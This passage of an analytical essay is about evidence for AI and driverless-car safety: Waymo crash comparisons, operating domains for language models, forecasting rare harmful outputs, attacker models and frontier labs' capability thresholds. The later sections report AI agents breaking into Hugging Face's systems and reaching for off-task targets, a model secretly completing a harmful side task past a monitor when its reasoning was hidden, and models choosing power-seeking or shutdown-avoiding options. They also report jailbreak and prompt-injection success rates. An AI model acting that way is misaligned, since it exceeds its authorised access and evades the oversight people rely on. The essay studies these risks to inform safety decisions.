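Waymo has since applied the same methods to all 271.3 million miles on its data page. The table shows some of the results. The intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's crash counts but not for uncertainty in the human figures.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
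|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94% to 98% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63% to 92% |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36% to 58% |

Waymo's 95% reduction in crashes with serious injuries or deaths means about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The interval for that reduction runs from about 85% to 99%.

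The comparison with human drivers can also be wrong for reasons other than chance. Waymo adjusts the crash figures for human drivers to match the parts of each city where its cars drive, but not the time of day. It also raises the human injury figures to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the overall reduction in injury crashes would still be large, but about 74% instead of 82%.

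*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, supports the general result. The researchers read the description of each crash and judged whether an ordinary driver would have reported it to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas from 2021 to 2024. According to Carrier Management (2026), this figure was based on 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, which gives an interval of roughly 59% to 75%, not counting any error in the judgements. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo drove few miles, its rate was 4% higher.

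These comparisons are good evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer crashes than human drivers on ordinary city streets. They don't establish safety in rare conditions, because a rare condition hardly affects the average. Suppose a condition accounts for one mile in a million, or about 271 of Waymo's miles, and in it the cars cause an injury crash once every ten miles, about 27,000 times the average human driver's rate. That would add 27 crashes to the roughly 183 in Waymo's data, and the overall reduction would fall only from 82% to 79%.

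The comparisons leave out some conditions. Waymo notes that its current cities get no appreciable snow, so neither its own data nor the human data include it. Both comparisons also exclude freeways from the human figures, although freeway closures were among the conditions that led to Waymo's recalls. Waymo says that its crash statistics don't determine whether the cars are "safe enough", which it assesses separately before each software release.

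Miles are also the wrong unit for failures that affect the whole fleet at once, such as those caused by a faulty update, because the number of independent trials is closer to the number of years or software releases. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Even if it runs for six years without a fleet-wide disaster, the yearly chance of one could still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. Evidence that the company installs updates on a few cars first, and can stop a bad update quickly, would be more useful for judging this risk than another 100 million miles of driving.

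### What a reviewer should ask to see

A reviewer should ask for evidence for each condition rather than a total. For example, a hypothetical taxi company might submit this table, where the limit for each condition is one serious failure in 10 million trips.

| Condition | Share of trips | Clean tests needed | Clean tests done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed lane | 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 | 31,000 on roads and tracks |
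| Officer directing traffic | 1 in 2,000 | 15,000 | 900 on roads |
| Flooded lane | 1 in 10,000 | 3,000 | 200,000 in simulation |
| Snow | Unknown | Unknown | None |

Only the evidence for closed lanes is sufficient. The 900 tests with an officer show only that such situations cause less than one serious failure in 600,000 trips, and that upper bound is about 17 times the limit. For flooded lanes, the reviewer needs to know how often the engineers compared the simulator with real water. Snow shouldn't be in the service range, and the company has to show what the taxi does if it starts to snow during a ride.

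The reviewer should also ask where the shares came from, how the company chose the test cases, which software version each test used, and who decided whether the taxi had passed. The record of failed tests matters as much as the record of passed ones. A system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing a test series of this size. If the company makes a change that doesn't help after each failure and tries again, up to ten series in all, the chance that at least one passes rises to 40%. A reviewer who sees only the series that passed can't tell whether the company fixed the system or got lucky.

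Several signs suggest that a company has claimed a wider range than its evidence supports. The company may quote total miles when asked about a particular condition, or count miles from before a major retraining. Its written range may cover a whole country while its tests come from three cities. It may also reclassify a failed test as outside the range after seeing the result, without changing where or when the taxi operates. The taxi will then keep meeting the condition on the road, but the company's records will show no failures inside the range.

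## Setting a range for general-purpose AI models

A driverless taxi company with no evidence about how its cars perform in snow can exclude snow from its service range, and a car can usually detect when snow starts to fall. A general-purpose language model accepts any text, so its range has no natural limit. One chat window may receive a recipe, a tax question and a description of chest pain within an hour. A 20-word request could take 10^80 forms with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Most of these are nonsense, but nobody can list the rest, and no sensor can detect which of them the model handles safely.

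### An ODD for language models

Khlaaf proposes writing an ODD for such systems anyway. Its categories are the five she uses to list hazards, rather than roads and weather. The table applies the five categories to an invented case, a model that summarises patients' notes for a hospital doctor.

| Category | What it covers | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Application | One of 17 fields, such as law or education | Human health |
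| Users and agents | Everyone who uses, builds or is affected by the system, and the role of any human checker | Doctor, patient, nurse who corrects errors |
| Vector | Where a problem can enter or spread, from training data to the user interface | Handwritten notes, scanned badly |
| Protected characteristics | Groups that a failure could hit hardest | Patients whose notes are in another language |
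| Assets | What the organisation could lose | Confidential records |

The assessor first specifies the application, then works through the other categories and identifies what could go wrong when they combine. The assessor grades each hazard on a grid of severity and frequency, adds measures to reduce the risk, and grades it again, until no undesirable risk remains. One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin cancer classifier that misses tumours on non-white skin because of gaps in its training data. Another is the distress of people who label hateful text for training, which is a hazard even before the system has users.

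Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess risk without such a description, because both the severity and the likelihood of a failure depend on the use. If a model drops the word "not" from one summary in 10,000, a student may lose a mark, but a patient may get a drug they are allergic to. Testing the model alone can measure its error rate on the test questions, but not how often the error will occur in a hospital or what effect it will have there.

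The argument is convincing, but the proposal is closer to a checklist for finding hazards than to a range with limits. A program cannot check whether a request belongs to "human health" as simply as a car can check whether visibility is below 100 metres. By a rough count, each application on the checklist has about 13,000 combinations of the other four categories, so an assessor has to use judgement to skip most of them. The frequency grades depend on failure probabilities that nobody can yet determine reliably.

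### What a fixed domain would give up

The main objection to a bounded domain is that the model would lose what makes it general. A village charity can use one model to translate a letter, check a budget and plan a jumble sale because nobody had to foresee those tasks. If the developer could offer only uses it had assessed, it would probably start with the most profitable ones and might never reach those the charity needs. Some of the lost uses would also have made people safer, such as explaining a warning label written in a language the reader doesn't know.

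A boundary can also cause harm. Suppose a pupil tells a chemistry tutor that their chest hurts after mixing two cleaning products. A tutor that answers only homework questions would turn the pupil away when they need to be told to get into fresh air and call for help.

The objection is strong against setting a single domain for the whole model, but weaker against excluding a few uses in which an error could kill many people, because a model that may not control a power station is still general. The tutor lets the pupil down only if its maker treats the service range and the safe range as the same thing. The service range can be the school syllabus, but the safe range has to include anything a pupil might type, just as a lift must hold its passengers when the power fails. The tutor needs a fallback that sends the pupil to someone who can diagnose them, but it doesn't have to make the diagnosis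 itself.

### A separate range for each deployment

A compromise is to keep the model general and write a separate range for each deployment, meaning each product or workplace that uses it. This follows Khlaaf's rule of one assessment per intended use. The company that deploys the model knows its users and controls the standing instructions, filters and connected tools. The tutor's maker might specify pupils aged 11 to 16, one syllabus, no web access and a teacher who reviews flagged conversations daily. A hospital using the same model would write a different range and need much stronger evidence. The developer would still be responsible for the part of the safe range that all deployments share, such as how the model responds to someone in danger.

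This works less well for a public chat assistant, which is meant to help with almost anything. Its developer can exclude a few high-harm uses and state what must never happen in the others, but the service range is still nearly unlimited.

Deployments of the same model also share its faults. Each company sees only its own requests, so a fault can look negligible to each of them even if it occurs every day across all the developer's customers.

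### How use alone widens the range

Suppose a model has a one-in-ten-million chance per request of giving a seriously harmful response, such as a fatal dose of a medicine.

| Requests | Harmful responses on average | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 billion | 100 | Practically certain |

A company that sends the model 1,000 requests a day would wait about 27 years on average for the first such response. A service with a billion requests a day would produce one every 14 minutes. Both use the same model for the same kind of requests, but the large service has to be safe in conditions that the small company can expect never to meet.

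The largest services do operate on this scale. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) write that people query language models billions of times a day. Dorman and Gillman (2026) conclude in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that behaviour nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent once the public uses a model.

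Ordinary testing can't confirm rates this low. If the developer of the large service tolerated one such response a year, the permitted rate would be 1 in 365 billion requests. By the rule of three, showing that the model meets this rate would take about 1.1 trillion tests without a single such response, equal to three years of the service's entire traffic.

As with taxis, a limit per request is reasonable for separate harms, such as a wrong dose that affects one patient. But if the model reveals how to make a weapon, the person who receives the answer can pass it on to others. One failure may then be enough to spread the instructions widely, so the developer needs a limit on the total across all requests.

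### Forecasting the worst request

Developers can't test a billion requests, so they have to extrapolate from fewer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) published a method for this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. It relies on the fact that a language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer the next. They call the chance that a given request produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. A test that samples one answer per request records only a pass or a failure, but the elicitation probability shows how likely each request that passed was to fail.

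The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score:

s = −ln(−ln p)

It then takes the ten highest scores in the test set and fits a straight line to them:

ln(1/n) = a × s + b

Here s is the score that one request in n exceeds, and a and b are constants fitted to the ten points. To forecast the worst request in a larger deployment, the developer puts in a larger n and solves for s.

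In an invented example, the worst request in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10^6, and the worst in 1,000 has one of 1 in 10^4, so the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4. If the scores stay on a straight line, the exponent falls by a third again with each further tenfold increase in requests, to about 2.7 for 10,000 requests and 1.8 for 100,000. These exponents give forecast probabilities of about 1 in 460 and 1 in 60. A developer who saw no harmful answers when testing 1,000 requests would therefore expect the worst of 100,000 requests to produce one about once in 60 tries.

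Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 requests for each substance and calculated how likely four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, were to reply with a specific harmful sentence. Using a fixed sentence takes little compute because it needs no repeated sampling, but it misses replies that give the same information in other words. The researchers used test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability of eliciting the sentence in deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 requests.

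The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a baseline that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The baseline does worse because the many ordinary requests determine its forecast for the few extreme ones. For a safety decision, a low forecast is more dangerous than a high one because it can lead a developer to release a model that isn't ready.

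Some of the misses were very large, though. The average error was 1.7 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Larger test sets made the forecasts more accurate. When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast a deployment of 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten.

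They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer in a whole deployment, with one answer per request. This chance can be high even if no single request is likely to produce one, because many small probabilities add up. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled real answers and checked them for a telltale keyword instead of relying on a fixed sentence. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5.

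Jones and colleagues ran another experiment relevant to setting a separate range for each deployment. They generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company uses to adapt a model to its product, and asked the model multiple-choice questions in which one option was bad, such as gaining power or avoiding being shut down. From a small sample of these prompts, they forecast the highest probability that the model would choose the bad option under any of thousands of other prompts. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. A developer could use such a forecast to estimate how badly its model might behave in the worst of its customers' products. But answers to artificial multiple-choice questions may not match what a model does in a real product.

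### When the forecast is too low

The method assumes that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution. It also assumes that users don't adapt their requests to the model's weaknesses, but attackers do. Even without attackers, requests can change when a company launches a product in another country or when a new drug becomes popular. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), such shifts can make catastrophic failures significantly more common.

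Another concern is how far the method has to extrapolate. In these tests the deployment was at most 900 times larger than the test set, whereas going from 1,000 requests to a billion is a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to such deployments because the line on a logarithmic plot has to continue only slightly further. This assumes that the line stays straight, which depends on the shape of the tail, as it does with floods. Nobody has checked that assumption over such a distance.

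Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real user prompts that had been flagged as toxic. They measured the probability that a model would begin its response with an offensive word. Their forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050 others, and the forecast was about 60 times too low.

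A test set can miss a rare kind of request altogether. If one request in 100,000 is in a dialect that confuses the model, a test set of 1,000 will probably contain none, and the forecast will reflect only the other requests. Random variation in the ten highest scores tends to raise the forecast, which fits the results of Jones and colleagues, but missing a kind of request lowers it. A developer therefore can't count on the forecast to err on the safe side.

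A better forecasting formula can't solve this if the common requests contain little information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum instead train the model so that its riskiest responses follow the line more closely. During training, they repeatedly split the requests into a small set and a large one, forecast the large set's highest scores from the small set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. They block any adjustment that would make the forecast more accurate by raising a request's risk.

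In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a version that changes the model less reduced the error by a factor of 3.3 in the median case. The forecast would probably still miss kinds of request that are also absent from the training data.

### Estimating rare answers

All these forecasts need the elicitation probability of each test request, which is expensive to measure when harmful answers are rare. If a request produces one in 10,000 answers, a tester who samples 500 will probably see none. Angell and colleagues get round this with importance sampling. They create an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activity so that it refuses less often. They then sample answers from the unsafe version and correct for the change by giving each harmful answer the weight

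w = (its probability under the original model) / (its probability under the unsafe version)

The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of samples. Suppose the unsafe version gives 250 harmful answers in 500 tries, and each is 5,000 times less likely under the original model. The weights then add up to 250 / 5,000, or 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimate of 1 in 10,000. In the experiments, these estimates matched those from plain repeated sampling but took 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

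Angell and colleagues also showed why a single answer per request isn't enough. They gave five small, openly available models 313 harmful requests, without tricks to get round the safety training. The table compares each model's most likely answer with 10,000 random samples.

| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
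| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A developer who compared only single answers would see no difference between the second and third models, although one is clearly worse at scale.

Rewording a request also often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Another model reworded 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate rose from about 1 in 200 billion to 1 in 670 for the most dangerous rewording. Estimates as low as the first are very uncertain, but the gap is still very large. Topics are therefore a poor way to describe where a model is safe, because the probability of a harmful answer can differ greatly between two versions of the same question.

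Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the rewordings to reliably predict the worst risk among the other 70%. This test was easier than a real deployment because they split the rewordings at random. Nearly every request had versions in both groups, so the rewordings they predicted closely resembled the ones they had measured. The method also requires access to the model's internals and another AI model, which can be wrong, to judge which answers are harmful. The experiments covered only single exchanges with models that don't reason at length before answering, so they provide little evidence about long conversations or agents.

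### Permissions as operating conditions for agents

An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as by running code, sending emails or paying invoices. Its permissions and the network around it are operating conditions, just as fog is for a car, because they affect whether the same output is safe. Suppose an agent misreads an invoice for £1,000 as £10,000. If it can only draft payments, a clerk may notice the error. If it can pay up to £2,000 by itself, the bank will reject the payment. If it can pay any amount, the company loses £9,000.

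A payment limit is a protective measure, like the limiter on the drug pump, so it doesn't lower the agent's severity class. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a review of agents that help run computer systems, concludes that reliability depends critically on the controls around the model, especially once an agent can make changes as well as read data. These controls determine what the agent may observe, which tools it may call and how unsafe actions are stopped. *Assured Autonomy* (2025) argues that systems with more autonomy need more explicit constraints.

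An agent may also be able to reach more than its written permissions suggest. If a company gives an agent access to a shared folder that contains an old file with the payroll password, the agent can reach the payroll system even though nobody gave it that access. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that some tests they had assumed were isolated from outside systems were not. Operators should therefore check isolation directly before they rely on it to limit what an agent can reach.

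*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an ODD for agents that covers who has authorised the agent and which social rules apply, such as privacy, as well as physical surroundings, sensors and context. Within this ODD, an "autonomy envelope" sets the agent's level of autonomy, the actions and tools it is permitted to use, and how long it may continue before a checkpoint. When conditions get worse, the envelope shrinks or a human takes over.

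The paper's example is a care robot that has to visit three rooms. One room is closed for a clinical procedure, so the system blocks that visit. The corridor to another is badly lit, so the robot may use it only below a set speed. The paper proposes separate checks of the plan before the robot sets off, the surroundings once its sensors have observed them, and the robot's movements as it acts. If each of these three checks fails to do its job for at most 1 plan in 1,000, at least one check fails for at most 3 plans in 1,000, even if the failures are linked. But an operator running 10,000 plans a day could still have up to 30 such cases daily. The paper argues for this design but doesn't test it, and one problem it leaves open is how to estimate those failure rates for real agents.

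Agents also increase the scale of use, because each task can involve hundreds of steps. If each step had a one-in-ten-million chance of causing serious harm, a million 200-step tasks a day would cause serious harm 20 times a day on average. Earlier steps also affect later ones. An agent that saves a wrong figure in step 3 may rely on it in step 50, in a situation that the agent created and no tester thought of.

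Stopping isn't always a safe fallback for an agent. If an agent moving customer records stops after deleting the old copies but before saving the new ones, the records are lost. An operator can reduce this risk by requiring the agent to save and check the new copies first, and by placing the checkpoint just before the deletion.

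## Setting the range of attackers and misuse to withstand

Forecasts of a model's rarest mistakes assume that users don't go looking for them. Because attackers do, a return period is as poor a guide here as it was for the mural that makes taxis brake. Attackers can also find a rare weakness much faster than it would turn up by chance, and then share it.

A lock with a four-digit code has 10,000 combinations, so a child playing with it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening it on any try. If the lock clicks whenever one digit is right, a thief who listens needs at most 40 tries. If he then posts the code online, anyone who reads it can open the lock on the first try.

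### Why the average misleads

An attack that rarely works on a single attempt can be much more likely to work if the attacker keeps trying. In a security test described by Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, an automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan made 200 attempts in each of 14 test cases in which Claude Fable 5.1 operated a computer. Two of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, or 0.07%, but they came in different test cases, so the attacker got through in 14% of the cases.

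The other test measured whether instructions hidden in emails or web pages could hijack Claude Haiku 5.5. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 7.1% of the time. The figure was 0.2% for coding tasks and 24.4% for tasks in which the model used a graphical interface. An attacker who can choose the task will choose one that uses a graphical interface, so the 7.1% average greatly understates that attacker's chance of success.

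Security engineers therefore define the range by the skill, money, access and time of the attackers a system must withstand. Potential harm affects this choice because a more dangerous system attracts stronger attackers and can also be more useful to them. For each group of attackers, the expected number of disasters per year is

M = a × s × v

Here a is the number of serious attempts a year, s is the chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards, and v is the chance that the model's help then leads to a disaster that wouldn't have happened without it. The table uses invented figures for two models, one with textbook knowledge and one that can replace a leading specialist.

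| Attackers | a | s | v, textbook model | v, specialist model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Well-funded teams | 2 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 |

With the textbook model, the two groups together cause a disaster about once in 980 years, nearly always through an amateur. The funded teams add little to the risk because their own scientists already have the knowledge the model provides. With the specialist model, the total rises to once in 48 years, and the funded teams account for 95% of it, so better protection against amateurs would barely reduce it. To return to the earlier rate, the developer has to cut the funded teams' chance of success from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000.

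Nobody has real figures for this table. Attackers don't report their attempts, and s can jump suddenly when somebody shares a technique, so security rules usually specify which attackers a system must withstand instead of setting a tolerable rate.

Time matters because many defences only delay an attacker. If guards reach a vault eight minutes after the alarm, the door must hold for at least that long to be much use. Similarly, monitoring an AI model can interrupt a cyberattack that takes hours, but it does little against someone who needs a single answer and already has it.

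### How other fields choose the attacker

In nuclear security, the IAEA recommends that the government define a design basis threat, which describes the insiders and outsiders a site's protection must defeat. It recommends this for theft of Category I material and for sabotage that could release a lot of radiation. A material's category depends on its type and quantity. Two kilograms of unirradiated plutonium is in Category I, for example, and 100 grams is in Category III. For material in lower categories, a state may use a simpler threat assessment.

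US nuclear rules contain separate design basis threats for sabotage and for theft of large quantities of weapons-usable material. Both include well-trained attackers who are willing to die and may have help from an insider. The exact number of attackers and their weapons are secret. Reactor owners don't have to design against an attack by an enemy state, because defending against that is the government's responsibility.

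IEC 62443, a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems, grades protection by the attacker it should stop. Security level 1 covers casual or accidental violations. Level 2 covers deliberate attacks that use simple means and few resources. Level 3 covers attacks that use sophisticated means, moderate resources and knowledge of industrial systems. Level 4 covers attacks with the same sophistication and knowledge, but with extensive resources and high motivation.

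The owner divides a plant into zones and sets a target level for each, after assessing what the risk would be without security measures. At a waterworks, the screen in the visitor centre might need level 1 and the chlorine pumps level 3, because an attacker who controls the pumps could poison a town. This again applies the principle of unmitigated consequence, but here a worse consequence means planning for a stronger attacker instead of a rarer storm. The standard doesn't give one formula for converting risk into a level, so two owners could assign different levels to the same pumps.

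For AI, researchers at RAND defined five security levels in 2024 for protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its owner's controls. Each level should stop most attacks by the corresponding group:

| Level | Attackers | Rough budget and time for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | $1,000, days |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | $10,000, weeks |
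| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | $1 million, months |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies, in a standard operation | $10 million, a year |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | $1 billion, years |

These levels rank attackers, so a developer still has to decide which level a particular model needs. AI companies decide this using capability thresholds, which classify models by the severity of what they could help someone do.

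### Anthropic's thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has four thresholds. Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk low.

| Threshold | Attackers in the industry recommendations | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) | Individuals and fairly small teams | Keep up its existing "ASL-3" protections |
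| Replaces scarce experts in developing new ones (CB-2) | Well-resourced, well-staffed groups | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, over more topics |
| Could sabotage the organisations that rely on it | The AI system itself | Report on its abilities, tendencies and monitoring |
| Automates the work of top research teams | Teams backed by leading states, malicious insiders and the AI itself | Security research, logs of all critical development, better internal testing, outside review |

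The attackers in the middle column get stronger as the potential harm rises. For CB-2, Anthropic has in mind a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, and a weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Anthropic suggests that stopping such teams would probably take security roughly equal to RAND's SL4.

Anthropic's plan widens the range differently. At CB-2, the company promises to apply protections of at least the same strength to more kinds of request, but it doesn't commit to stopping the stronger attackers who would benefit most from such a model. In the invented example, a funded team could still get past the protections one time in ten.

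Anthropic introduced a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) with Claude Opus 4, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). They are meant to make a model harder to use for catastrophic harm and its weights harder to steal. Anthropic planned several layers against misuse: access controls, programs called classifiers that check requests and answers as they appear, slower checks afterwards, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards.

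A developer has to attack the whole system at once and measure how much effort a successful attack takes. It can't simply multiply the failure rates of the separate layers of defense, because an attacker searches for a request that all of them miss.

ASL-3 security also excludes some attackers. In May 2025 Anthropic left out sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. It argued that the danger at this level comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak is more likely to lead to this than theft is. This is reasonable if a thief keeps the weights private, but a single theft also gives large numbers of people an unguarded model if the thief publishes them.

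Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as having reached CB-1 and gives it ASL-3 protections. It concluded that the model hadn't reached CB-2, because expert testers found that it struggled to produce new ideas and sometimes misrepresented research after relying only on abstracts. The model also made scientific errors that users without the relevant expertise didn't notice.

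Even so, Anthropic added broader safeguards to Opus 5.5 that restrict biology research with both helpful and harmful uses. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which is also at CB-1 but much weaker at developing new weapons, doesn't have them. Protections therefore increase between thresholds as well as at them, which is sensible when nobody can say exactly where a threshold lies. The broader safeguards also make Opus 5.5 less useful to honest biologists.

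For some users, Anthropic loosens the safeguards and restricts access instead. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but Mythos, whose safeguards allow more work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, is available only through a security product and programmes for trusted users. The safety of Mythos therefore depends more on how well Anthropic checks its customers and on whether they protect their accounts.

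### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. It sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. In biology, a model at the High level could help a novice make a known weapon, while one at the Critical level could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new weapon, or complete the whole process without a human.

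A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, because developers could lose control of it or somebody could misuse it inside the company. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI lists three arguments a developer could make about malicious users: they can't get dangerous help from the model, monitoring will catch them before they do too much harm, or only trustworthy people have access. One measure it suggests is how often expert testers succeed relative to the resources they use. This is a better measure than a failure rate per request because it shows which attackers have the resources to succeed. Unlike RAND, however, OpenAI doesn't use budget or skill to rank the outsiders and insiders it wants to keep from accessing its model weights.

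The Critical level was hypothetical until August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that level for Astra, a model it was still developing. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that Astra had reached it. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026).

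Before the release, OpenAI strengthened Astra's refusals, added monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions, and applied stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. It initially restricted advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later. In OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would still have a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. Refusals alone therefore wouldn't justify giving everyone the full capabilities, because classifiers, monitoring and access limits have to stop the attempts that get through.

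OpenAI warned that these protections might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. In ChatGPT, users may have to review a flagged action, while a task running through the company's programming interface stops, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring in the company's research systems adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

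### When the attacker is the model

Both companies also plan for a model that causes harm without a malicious user. OpenAI had a recent reason to do so, because its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber test. It then built a similar test with tempting targets outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach them in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. By the rule of three, no attempts in 100 runs would still be consistent with a true rate of up to 3%. The result would also be weaker evidence if the model could detect that it was being tested, which Anthropic expects future models to be increasingly able to do.

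Here too, the result depends on the attacker's access. Anthropic tested whether Opus 5.5 could secretly carry out a harmful side task while a monitor watched. The monitor almost always caught the model when it could read the model's written reasoning, but when the reasoning was hidden, the model succeeded 49% of the time on one test. A developer who relies on the first result has to make sure that monitors can still read the reasoning and that the reasoning still reflects what the model is doing.

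### Who decides, and what happens to the promises

A nuclear operator doesn't choose its own design basis threat, and US inspectors test its guards with mock attacks. AI developers, by contrast, write their own thresholds and judge whether their models have crossed them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer approve its risk reports. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can do it without the internal safety group, although the board can reverse it.

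The thresholds leave plenty of room for judgement. Anthropic estimates that a model able to replace its researchers would score about 85% on an internal engineering test. Opus 5.5 scored well below that, at 55.8%, but Anthropic wrote the test and chose the 85% figure. In May 2026 it also reworded the CB-2 threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the threshold had covered help for moderately resourced teams with expert support, and now requires a model that can stand in for a world-leading specialist. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording seems harder to meet, since a model could help such a team considerably without replacing a specialist.

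*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objects that OpenAI's safeguard rules don't specify a level of assurance and so aren't much of a commitment. The objection still applies to Astra. OpenAI requires safeguards that "robustly prevent" malicious use and "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but it gives no tolerable failure rate and no budget that an attacker must exceed, so an outsider can't calculate whether Astra passes.

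The companies reply, in part, that fixed lists become outdated. Anthropic found specific lists of controls too rigid for future models, and now prefers to state what a developer must argue and which attackers the argument must cover. It also agrees that outsiders should judge, and writes that third parties governing all frontier developers would probably be the best way to implement its recommendations. But it requires outside review only when a model has crossed the automated research threshold and the public report omits important information, or when its oversight trust asks for a review. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, examined Opus 5.5's research abilities, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's.

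Companies that judge their own models don't always choose a quick release. Anthropic applies CB-1 protections although it isn't certain that its models have reached that level, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development. But both companies acted voluntarily, and both have also weakened or stretched their rules.

Anthropic's 2024 policy kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Since the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic promises to delay a model only if it has reached the automated research threshold, and then only in certain circumstances, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead or when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures. A model that had crossed only CB-2 wouldn't trigger a promised delay, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

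Astra was the first test of OpenAI's rule about halting development. The company paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and restarted its largest run on 28 August. In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it was still rewriting the framework in mid-August 2026. OpenAI says the new safeguards were sufficient by the time it released the model. That may be right, but the company specified them while some of the work they were supposed to precede was under way.

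Anthropic defends its change by arguing that if one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its influence and its ability to do safety research. A related clause in OpenAI's framework says the company may lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

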